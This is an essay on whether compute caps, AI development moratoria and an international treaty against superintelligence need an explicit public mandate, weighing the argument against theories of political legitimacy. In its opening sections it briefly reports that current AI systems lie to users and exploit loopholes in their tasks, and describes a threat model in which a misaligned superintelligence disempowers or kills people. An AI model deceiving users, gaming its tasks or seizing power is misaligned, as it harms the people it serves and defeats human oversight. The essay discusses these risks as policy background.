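# Democratic legitimacy as an argument for mass mobilization on AI risk

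## The proposed measures and the argument for a public mandate

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe want governments to go far beyond ordinary regulation. They propose legal limits on computing power, a halt to the development of the most capable systems, or a treaty that would bind every country. According to the argument from democratic legitimacy, a government should not impose such costly and coercive measures on the advice of a few experts, however good the advice. It needs the public's explicit authorization, which private persuasion of officials cannot supply, so people who want the measures must mobilize the public. Legitimacy here means an authority's moral right to make and enforce a decision, which it can lack even when the decision is legal, popular or wise.

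### Why some researchers want a halt

Many AI companies aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Researchers call a system that far surpasses humans at all or nearly all such tasks a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build one yet. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Their worry starts from how developers make modern AI. A system's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than written line by line by engineers. Nobody can look at the weights and tell for certain why the system made a given choice, or adjust them by hand so that it pursues a particular goal.

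Meanwhile, AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human interests (a problem researchers call misalignment) might disempower or kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Scher and colleagues add that AI systems may take over AI research, and might then become substantially superhuman within months or a few years. As evidence that developers are unprepared, they point to current systems, which lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Human extinction is an inference from this evidence, and experts differ widely on how likely it is.

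In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because no superintelligence has been built, but some of the people who give high estimates build AI systems themselves. In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and its competitor OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade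 above 10%.

Even if company leaders share some of this fear, each expects the others to carry on, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind without reducing the danger. This is the reason for turning to governments, which can require all the companies to stop together. Some people might also support a halt because of other risks, such as mass unemployment, the use of AI to make biological weapons, or the concentration of power in a few hands.

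### A compute cap

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Regulators like this measure because chips are hard to hide. Frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, requires thousands of specialized, expensive chips made by only a few suppliers.

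Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that developers could not retrain some existing models from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. Each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third, so a system that takes *C* operations today would take roughly *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. The top of the monitored range is 100 times the bottom, and 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100. At that pace, in a little over four years a run at the bottom of the range could produce what a run at the top produces now. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the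 cap, eventually to the level of ordinary home computers, or restrict research into algorithms as well. Lifting the cap all at once would also be dangerous, because any improvements in algorithms made while it was in force would allow a sudden jump in ability.

### A moratorium

A moratorium, or pause, is a legal halt to a kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A bill now before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

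The pause would apply to any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the head of a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and developers could not deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end when the department had its full staff and had set the required safety rules. The proposal sets no date for this, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and officials got it running.

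Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would then need federal authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and that each model would need approval before deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Chatbots already on the market would not automatically become illegal. Some people who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

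The definition of superintelligence in the proposed permanent ban has changed. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Three weeks later, the release that the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defined it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. A machine that only equalled people over a broad range of tasks would meet the first performance threshold but not the second. Even under the narrower wording, regulators must decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes too much, a difficulty that TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national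 emergency'* raises. OpenAI, by contrast, has described limits that would rise as safety techniques improve.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and as of 2 December 2026 it had not advanced since being referred to committee. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats, who won the November elections, take control of both chambers and of which bills come to a vote. The bill would still be some way from becoming law. It comes from the party's progressive wing, other Democrats may not want it, and President Trump, whose administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, could veto it.

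### An international treaty

A national law leaves other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Sanders and Casar address this by making international agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy. The MIRI researchers' draft agreement, published in November 2025, shows what such an agreement might contain.

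The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Members would enforce the two compute lines and ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here, because algorithms would keep improving if the agreement limited only chips.

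Verification would begin with finding the chips that already exist. Intelligence and police agencies would trace sales, require owners to report their holdings, watch for unusual power consumption and inspect sites at short notice. Other officials would track new chips from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines inside. To detect banned research, governments would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the people able to do it, who are estimated to number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If a state cheated or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

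The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift them only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require, for instance, a research field that had been solving alignment problems for years. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. Governments would also gain surveillance powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, since between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive and to obey its owners. Readers who doubt this would see the added surveillance as a risk with no offsetting benefit.

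Another obstacle, which the draft acknowledges at the outset, is that the political will for it does not exist. It suggests starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency between governments, and building up.

### Inside game and outside game

The political will for the proposed measures might come about through insider lobbying or mass mobilization. Insider lobbying means trying to change policy through direct contact with officials, legislators or companies, without organizing the public. Mass mobilization means organizing large numbers of ordinary people to press for a policy by protesting, petitioning, contacting their representatives and voting.

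People in AI safety have argued for some years about two strategies, often called the "inside game" and the "outside game". An American campaigner for a pause in AI development borrowed the terms from animal advocacy in 2023. The inside game means working within the system one wants to change, for example by taking a job at an AI company or quietly seeking influence in government. The outside game means putting pressure on the system from outside. AI safety advocates had relied almost entirely on the inside game, partly because most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction until ChatGPT appeared.

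Her case for campaigning outside government was strategic. In animal advocacy, one group could welcome a meat producer's investment in a meat alternative while another campaigned against the same producer, and she thought the hostile campaign made the friendly group easier to deal with. She thought quiet work in government left a large opportunity unused, but she did not claim it was illegitimate. She also limited the public's role. Campaigners would show what people wanted a law to achieve and why, and legislatures would work out the mechanism, since few people will march over whether a threshold is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

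### The argument in four premises

The argument from legitimacy asks more of mobilization than a better bargaining position. It asks for a public mandate: authorization by the public, through a recognized procedure, of a particular measure or a clearly described kind of measure. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Compute caps, moratoria and treaties of this sort are drastic enough to need more than a government's ordinary authority.
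2. Only an explicit public mandate supplies that further authority.
3. Insider lobbying cannot produce a public mandate.
4. Mass mobilization can.

Therefore, people who want these measures should mobilize the public.

In this argument, a measure is drastic if it is coercive, costly to many people, long-lasting or hard to reverse. Prison terms of 20 years and a ban, possibly lasting decades, on lines of research easily meet that description. Premise 1 also claims that drastic measures need a special kind of authority. That claim is harder to defend, because legislatures regularly pass coercive and expensive laws by ordinary majorities.

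The key words in premise 2 are "only" and "explicit". Elections already authorize governments to govern, but under this premise that general permission does not extend to a halt in AI development that voters never had occasion to consider. Sanders expresses a similar idea in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where he insists that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". However, he proposes an ordinary bill, which Congress could pass without specially consulting the people.

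Lobbying can lead indirectly to a public mandate, even though Premise 3 looks true by definition because insider lobbying leaves the public out. A lobbyist may privately persuade a legislator who then campaigns openly for a moratorium and wins an election on it. Premise 4, by contrast, overstates what a movement can do. Marching crowds are not the public and do not follow a recognized procedure, so a movement can at most bring about a vote or an election in which the public gives its authorization.

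Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow. Mobilization might produce a mandate without being the best way to get one. If a government could hold a referendum on the question without a mass movement, the premises would support the referendum just as strongly. The conclusion also depends on a movement being able to succeed before the danger arrives.

### The moral and the practical version

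People who say that a pause "needs a public mandate" may be making a moral claim or a practical one. The moral claim is that a government would do wrong to impose these measures without a mandate, even if they worked. The practical claim is that the measures would not pass, or would not last, without a mandate.

Suppose that a government adopted a compute cap as a technical rule, few people noticed, and it lasted twenty years. The practical requirement would be false for that cap, but the moral objection would still apply. A moratorium with an overwhelming mandate might still fail because a rival country refused to join. The two versions of the argument also call for different evidence. History and polling can show whether measures survive without public backing, but not whether a government has the right to impose them. One link between the versions is perceived legitimacy, people's belief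 that an authority has the right to decide, which affects whether they comply.

Advocates often have the practical version in mind. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of advanced general-purpose AI, offers a clear case. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a post from 2026, list five conditions for a pause:

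1. a public mandate, visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. sufficient agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework ready for use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI sees its role as building the public mandate, political will and readiness for a triggering event, and it leaves elite agreement and technical design mostly to experts and policy organizations. Under the first condition, a mandate is measured by its effect on politicians' incentives. The supporting example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Nothing in the example suggests that she doubted her right to act.

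A movement that aimed only at this could succeed with a committed minority if politicians feared its votes. Under the moral version of the argument, that would not be enough, because a minority cannot authorize a measure on behalf of everyone else. Broad but passive approval can provide that authorization without making politicians act. In September 2026, 68% of likely voters in a Data for Progress survey supported the proposal by Sanders and Casar, as Common Dreams reported, but the bill stayed in committee. In PauseAI's post, da Rui and Fournes use moral language when they complain that AI companies are racing ahead "without democratic buy-in", but they do not apply the same test to a pause.

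### The opposing view

The opposing view is that experts and officials may act legitimately before the public has made up its mind. Voters choose representatives partly so that someone will study questions that most people have no time for, and they can remove those representatives afterwards. A representative who acts on their own judgement of the public's interest is called a trustee, and a trustee who waited for instructions in an emergency would be failing at the job. Protecting people from lethal products is also one of the least controversial things that governments do. In the speech covered by Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders himself pointed out that a health department would shut a restaurant whose food made customers sick. Health departments do this without holding a referendum. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before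 anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to police its use as well as its training, and that more chips spread around the world with every delay. If a mandate takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive, a government that insists on one leaves the decision with companies that nobody elected. People who hold this view can still give the public the last word by having officials act first, explain themselves openly, and let voters keep or repeal the measure at the next election.

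## Legitimacy, and why drastic measures may need more of it

According to premise 1, compute caps, moratoria and treaties are drastic enough to need more than a government's ordinary authority. Whether that is true depends on what makes a measure drastic and on where ordinary authority comes from, which philosophers have argued about for centuries.

### What legitimacy is not

People often mistake other merits of a decision for the moral right to make and enforce it.

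A decision can be legal, popular or wise without being legitimate. The pass laws of apartheid South Africa, which restricted where Black people could live and work, were legal, but the people they bound had no equal vote for the parliament that made them. If a crowd burns down the house of a man everyone hates, the approval of the whole town gives the crowd no right to do it. Wisdom doesn't confer the right either. A town council that picks the worse of two bridge designs is still entitled to pick, and the engineer who drew the better one may not go ahead and build it. The philosopher David Estlund has pressed this point against rule by experts.

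Perceived legitimacy is harder to keep separate, because social scientists often just call it "legitimacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people under it believed in it, whether from respect for tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in the law. A king whose subjects all think God appointed him has perceived legitimacy, but he may still have no right to rule. Weber cared about belief because he thought faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can. The treaty the MIRI researchers drafted would need that stability. Its inspectors would rely partly on whistleblowers to find banned research, and researchers who thought no one had the right to impose the ban would have little reason to report it.

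Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice, at least for John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work is the starting point for much of the recent debate. Rawls thought institutions could be legitimate but unjust. On his view, a legislature could therefore have the right to pass a moratorium even if it treats AI companies unfairly.

### What an ordinary majority may do

Suppose a national legislature, after open debate, passes an indefinite moratorium on frontier AI by 52% to 48%. No party mentioned a moratorium at the last election. Does the legislature have the right to do this?

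Under Rawls's "liberal principle of legitimacy", political power is legitimate only when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applies a similar test, the criterion of reciprocity, to particular laws. People who support a law must sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for it as officials are sufficient. They must also reasonably think that other citizens, as free and equal people, might reasonably accept those reasons. When officials and citizens all reason this way about a fundamental question, a law backed by a majority is legitimate and binds even those who think a different law would have been more reasonable.

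The 52% moratorium could pass this test. Physical safety is a reason that people of any religion or none can accept. Rawls requires only that others could reasonably accept a reason, and many reasonable people do accept this one, so opponents could not rule it out just because forecasts of extinction are contested. The moratorium would fail the test if its sponsors were using safety as a cover for protecting established AI companies from new rivals.

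Rawls does not require voters to approve the moratorium themselves. He notes that citizens in a representative government vote for representatives and not for particular laws, and that the referendums American states and localities hold rarely concern fundamental questions. But he also argues that farsighted leaders cannot get a misinformed and cynical public to accept sound reforms. For example, he thought that sensible changes to American Social Security, such as gradually raising the retirement age, had no chance. Campaigners can use this argument to support the practical version of the case for a mandate but not the moral version, because it is about what leaders can achieve.

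Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, derives democratic authority from equality. People disagree about what justice requires, so a government that enacted its own theory of justice would look unfair to people who held a different one. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, a principle he calls public equality. It can do this by giving everyone an equal say in collective decisions, along with liberal rights and an economic minimum. A democratic assembly that meets these conditions has authority even when it passes laws that many people consider unjust.

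That authority lapses if the assembly knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights. It is also weakened when there is a persistent minority, meaning a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way. AI developers who lose one close vote are not a persistent minority, and a limit on the size of training runs does not obviously violate anyone's core rights. A ban on research comes closer to doing so, especially if it stops people from publishing or discussing their ideas. If such a ban did violate a core right, a referendum would not make it legitimate, because on Christiano's account the majority has no authority to violate such rights.

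In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people" to distinguish two kinds of argument for legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation: people should obey the laws because the laws express their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation. If the danger from AI is real, a race between AI companies that none of them can safely leave is that kind of problem.

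Scharpf thinks a majority vote is not enough by itself. On the input side, a majority may overrule a minority only if it gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which requires a sense of common fate. On the output side, rights, independent courts and elections must keep the majority from abusing its power. The 52% moratorium has ordinary input legitimacy, because voters chose the legislators. Its output legitimacy depends on whether it works, and a moratorium in one country might fail if a foreign company soon catches up. A treaty would be more likely to solve the problem, but it would give decisions to an international council far from any voter. In a later essay, Scharpf writes that he would now give output legitimacy priority, which would favour the treaty. Even so, the treaty's defenders would have trouble proving that it had worked, because people would see no catastrophe whether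 the moratorium had prevented one or the danger had never been real.

Instrumental accounts rest authority on results alone. Richard Arneson, a leading defender of this view, argues in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. He applies this test to a system of government over many years, not to each decision, so the 52% moratorium could be legitimate even if it turned out to be a mistake. Its legitimacy would depend on whether countries do better over time when legislatures can settle such questions by ordinary majorities than when they must wait for special mandates.

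The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied a similar idea to individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "normal justification thesis" holds that an authority is legitimate for a person if they are likely to do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. An AI company in a race fits this well, because an order that stops all the companies lets it act on its reason to avoid contributing to a catastrophe. But if the danger is imaginary, the order only hinders the company. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether the order is legitimate, and Raz's thesis gives them no separate way to settle that.

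Philosophers have also tried to combine these approaches. In a 2023 book, Fabienne Peter argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, and asks what to think of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate-related threats. On a view like hers, a legislature that ignored good evidence of danger from AI might also fall short of legitimacy.

Nothing so far implies that a moratorium needs a special mandate merely because it is costly. Some theories of legitimacy are stricter. Rousseau holds that nobody can represent another person's will, so laws are legitimate only if citizens take an active part in justifying them. John Simmons, following Locke, holds that a state can create a duty to obey only for people who have actually consented to it. Both theories cast doubt on the 52% moratorium, but they cast the same doubt on a speed limit passed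 by the same legislature. On Simmons's view, even a referendum would not bind the losers unless they had agreed to be bound. Defending premise 1 therefore requires a reason that applies to drastic laws but not to ordinary ones.

### Five criteria, applied to three measures

Five features of a measure might supply that reason:

1. **Coercion.** The more severely a state restrains or punishes people, the more it has to justify.
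2. **Breadth of cost.** A measure that takes something valuable from millions of people affects many who had no part in the debate.
3. **Duration.** A law that lasts for decades binds people who were too young to vote when it passed, or not yet born.
4. **Difficulty of reversal.** Voters can always throw out the politicians responsible, but that is little comfort if the next government cannot undo what they did.
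5. **Reach beyond the deciding country.** Some of the people a measure affects may have no vote on it at all. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France.

The table applies these criteria to a few weeks' suspension of one model (like that of an Anthropic model in June 2026), a national law capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and a treaty moratorium with no end date, like the one the MIRI researchers propose.

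| Criterion | Short suspension of one model | Statutory compute cap | Indefinite treaty moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | An order to one company | A ban on all larger training runs, with penalties and inspections | Similar bans, plus limits on research and sanctions against states |
| Breadth of cost | The developer and its customers, many of whom can switch to another model | Frontier developers, their investors, and everyone who would have used better systems | The same groups in every member country |
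| Duration | Weeks | Until repeal | Possibly decades |
| Difficulty of reversal | Low: the company turns the model back on | Moderate: a new majority can repeal the law, but a sudden repeal could be dangerous | High: a country that leaves may face sanctions and sabotage |
| Reach | Foreign customers lose the model for a time | Foreign users miss out on future models from that country | Members bind one another and put pressure on countries that refuse to join |

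The short suspension is not drastic on any of the five. That could change if officials kept renewing it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper about whether a superintelligence could ever govern legitimately, repeats the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. If officials renew a suspension every month for three years, its critics should judge it as a three-year measure.

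The compute cap falls in the middle, but it would become more drastic as lawmakers lowered it to keep pace with better algorithms. A law that began by restricting perhaps a dozen companies could eventually restrict universities and hobbyists. Legislators who vote for the original law are not clearly authorizing those later restrictions.

The treaty moratorium is drastic on every criterion. Its reach in particular makes it hard to justify with a national mandate alone. Christiano thinks that foreigners should have some say in what happens in the United States, and that for now they can get it through negotiation between governments. This works only if the governments represent their citizens and do not take unfair advantage of one another. China, which any such treaty would need, does not hold competitive national elections. Even a nine-to-one American vote for the treaty would not make it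 more legitimate for people in China, or for people in a third country whose AI projects the coalition disrupted.

### When constitutions require more than a majority

Many constitutions require more than an ordinary legislative majority for some decisions. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Ireland amends its constitution only by referendum. In Switzerland, amending the constitution or joining a supranational community requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. But an ordinary legislative majority can usually raise taxes, close down an industry or pass laws that send people to prison.

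Special procedures mostly protect the rules under which later majorities will decide, and have little to do with how much a decision costs. Without them, a party with 52% of the seats could rewrite the election law or abolish the courts and so make itself hard to remove. Joining a supranational body raises a related worry, because it gives other people the power to make future laws. These procedures are a poor precedent for requiring a special mandate for a compute cap, which is an ordinary rule though an expensive one, but a better precedent for a treaty that lets an international council change the limits later. The American rule that two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty is consistent with this distinction.

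Supermajority rules also have drawbacks. If a measure needs a share *q* of the votes, a share of just over 1 − *q* can block it, so each opponent counts for about *q*/(1 − *q*) supporters. Under a two-thirds rule, each opponent counts for two supporters. That is hard to reconcile with an equal say for everyone, so a believer in public equality should want such rules to be rare. Scharpf adds that, when preferences conflict, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. Supermajority rules also favour the status quo. This makes sense for a constitution that has worked tolerably for a long time, but with AI the status quo is the development of more powerful systems, and people disagree about whether that is safe.

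### The objection from war and conscription

Legislatures lawfully make decisions without a special mandate that are at least as grave as a moratorium. Scharpf notes that the democratic state can tax its residents, requisition their property and require them to risk their lives. In August 1941 the US House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend drafted soldiers' service. Congress can declare war by a simple majority. In January 1947 a small committee of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later.

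Conscription is more coercive than any compute cap. War does greater harm to more people, is much harder to undo, and kills foreigners who had no vote. If a majority of one is enough to keep men in uniform before their country has entered a war, it seems odd to say that a larger majority is not enough to stop companies from training very large AI models.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that these cases show only what is legal, and that governments that conscripted people without asking the public may have had no right to do it. Some governments did ask. Australians voted down conscription for service overseas in 1916 and 1917, and in 1942 the Canadian government held a vote to release it from its promise not to impose overseas conscription. But politics explains much of this, since the Australian prime minister could not get conscription through the Senate and the Canadian prime minister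 had given his word. The reply also implies that the United States had no right to draft soldiers against Nazi Germany because it never held a referendum, which few people would accept.

Appealing to emergency does not work much better. A country under attack may have no time to consult its people, but supporters of a moratorium believe that they face an emergency too. If they are right about the danger, the exception would also cover them.

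The best reply is that a legislature may take very grave decisions by ordinary majorities because it keeps the power to stop. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so every newly elected House has to decide again whether to pay for a war. The draft law of 1940 required only twelve months of service, so the House had to vote again in 1941. An indefinite treaty moratorium is different if leaving it would expose the country to sanctions or sabotage from the other members.

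This reply is strong but does not fully answer the objection. A vote to end a war does not bring back the dead, and Britain still has nuclear weapons almost eighty years after that committee met. In these cases later legislatures could change the policy but could not undo its effects, and most people still think the first legislature or government was entitled to act. The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 1, that a legislature needs more than its ordinary authority when it takes decisions away from later legislatures. A compute cap that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it does not take decisions away from later legislatures.

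### A sliding scale or a threshold

As worded, premise 1 implies that ordinary authority is enough for measures below some threshold of drasticness but not for those above it. The five criteria do not support such a threshold, because each is a matter of degree, a measure can rank high on one and low on another, and there is no common unit for adding them up. It is unclear, for example, whether a severe ban that lasts a week is more drastic than a mild one that lasts thirty years.

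The criteria fit a sliding scale much better, in which more drastic measures need more authorization. In another paper, Scharpf describes legitimacy as relational rather than a fixed property of policies or political systems. If he is right, the same parliament could have enough legitimacy to suspend one model for a month but too little to bind the country for fifty years. Constitutions use fixed thresholds such as two-thirds because officials need a rule they can apply, not because the moral position changes at exactly that point. The scale has an upper limit if Christiano is right that no amount of public support authorizes a majority to violate core rights.

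A sliding scale makes the argument for mobilization more plausible, because it explains why a treaty lasting decades should need more authorization than a parking regulation. It also makes the argument less demanding, since the extra authorization need not be an explicit public mandate. A legislature could instead publish its evidence, set an expiry date, require a second vote after the next election, or seek support from several parties. For the short suspension, an agency acting under an existing law would probably be enough. For a compute cap, an ordinary statute with an expiry date seems sufficient if the legislature votes again whenever it substantially lowers the limit. Only the indefinite treaty moratorium firmly supports premise 1.

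Political theorists in the eighteenth century already held that graver questions call for a result closer to unanimity and that urgent ones can be decided by a smaller margin. People who fear superintelligence think the question is both grave and urgent, so the two rules conflict. Lawmakers can follow both by passing a temporary measure quickly and requiring broader approval for it to last. Switzerland's constitution lets parliament pass an emergency law that otherwise has no basis in the constitution. The law takes effect at once but lapses after a year unless a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it.

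## Who needs the mandate, those who build or those who would stop them

Under premise 1, people who would stop AI development need special authority, while people who continue it apparently need none. But building a superintelligence is also drastic by most of the criteria that made the treaty moratorium drastic. If it went wrong, the harm would cross borders and reach everyone on Earth, and no later government could undo it. Building looks milder only on coercion, since a company that trains a model doesn't give anyone orders, but people still can't opt out of the danger.

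Sanders made a related complaint on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington forum he headlined with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution". He blamed Congress under both parties and said that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology*, an appeal to his constituents in the Waterbury Roundabout, he wrote that "all Americans" must make these decisions in a democratic society.

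The complaint that AI companies lack the public's consent is partly unfair, because Americans elected the presidents and legislators who chose not to regulate AI. But electing a government that leaves an industry alone does not mean agreeing to everything the industry might do.

### The reversal argument

The complaint can be turned into an argument that the builders are the ones who need a mandate:

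1. Building a superintelligence imposes a risk of death on everyone.
2. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on other people needs their consent or the approval of a fair public procedure.
3. The AI companies have neither.
4. Therefore, the companies lack the authority to build a superintelligence.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi ride that illustrates why consent matters. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. AI's possible benefits are much larger than five minutes saved, and 8 billion people are harder to ask than three, but the driver did ask for his passengers' consent.

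AI companies sometimes explain themselves to the public and occasionally consult it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its AI model Claude to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the company's openness but argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. Abiri also recalls a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner organization invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for such a document. The result overlapped with Anthropic's own version by only about half. Consultation is therefore feasible and can change the answer. But the company was free to ignore the advice, which concerned how a model should behave, not whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build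 Superintelligence* objects that companies promise democracy will flourish once superintelligence arrives, but reject democratic input on whether to build it.

### Whether people have a right against risk

Step 2 depends on whether people have a right not to be put at risk, in addition to a right not to be harmed, which moral philosophers dispute. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber happens to be empty, and the man is unharmed and never finds out. Most people would still say that the player violated his rights and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to prevent it.

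The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends such a right. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, if it is wrong to put someone at risk, the wrong must lie in imposing the risk, not in any injury that follows. Smith lists him among the philosophers who think that a risk can itself harm someone, for instance by reducing their autonomy. On this view, a company that risked everyone's life would have wronged everyone even if nobody was hurt.

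The usual objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid almost everything. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, replies that rights are not absolute. If you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, though I will owe you compensation. McCarthy concludes that someone may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a harm of 10 units counts the same as a 1% chance of a harm of 100 units. The larger the risk, the larger the benefit needed to justify it. Some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so great that in normal circumstances no benefit to others would justify them without that person's consent.

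Scher and colleagues report that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If that is right, building superintelligence, like exposing people to radiation, requires the consent of those put at risk. McCarthy excuses people from seeking consent when it would be unduly onerous, but only for risks that the benefits already justify. AI companies therefore could not excuse themselves by saying they cannot ask everyone, just as a doctor who wanted to irradiate a whole city could not say it had too many people to ask.

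McCarthy also thinks governments may punish people who impose impermissible risks, if the punishment is proportionate and follows proper procedures. On this view, the reversal argument could support a halt, since a ban would protect people's rights as well as restrict companies. The ban would still have to be a public law, because a company's lack of permission to impose a risk does not give a campaigner or an official the authority to stop it.

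### Why everyone's consent is too much to ask

A plane that flies over a city of a million people exposes each of them to a tiny risk that it will crash on them. If the flight needed everyone's consent, one refusal would stop it. If each person independently had a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be 0.999 to the power of a million, or less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Even if each person's chance of refusing were one in a million, the plane would have only a 37% chance of being allowed to take off. Asking everyone would take more than eleven days at one second per person, and the airline would have to ask again for the next flight because some people would have changed their minds or moved to the city.

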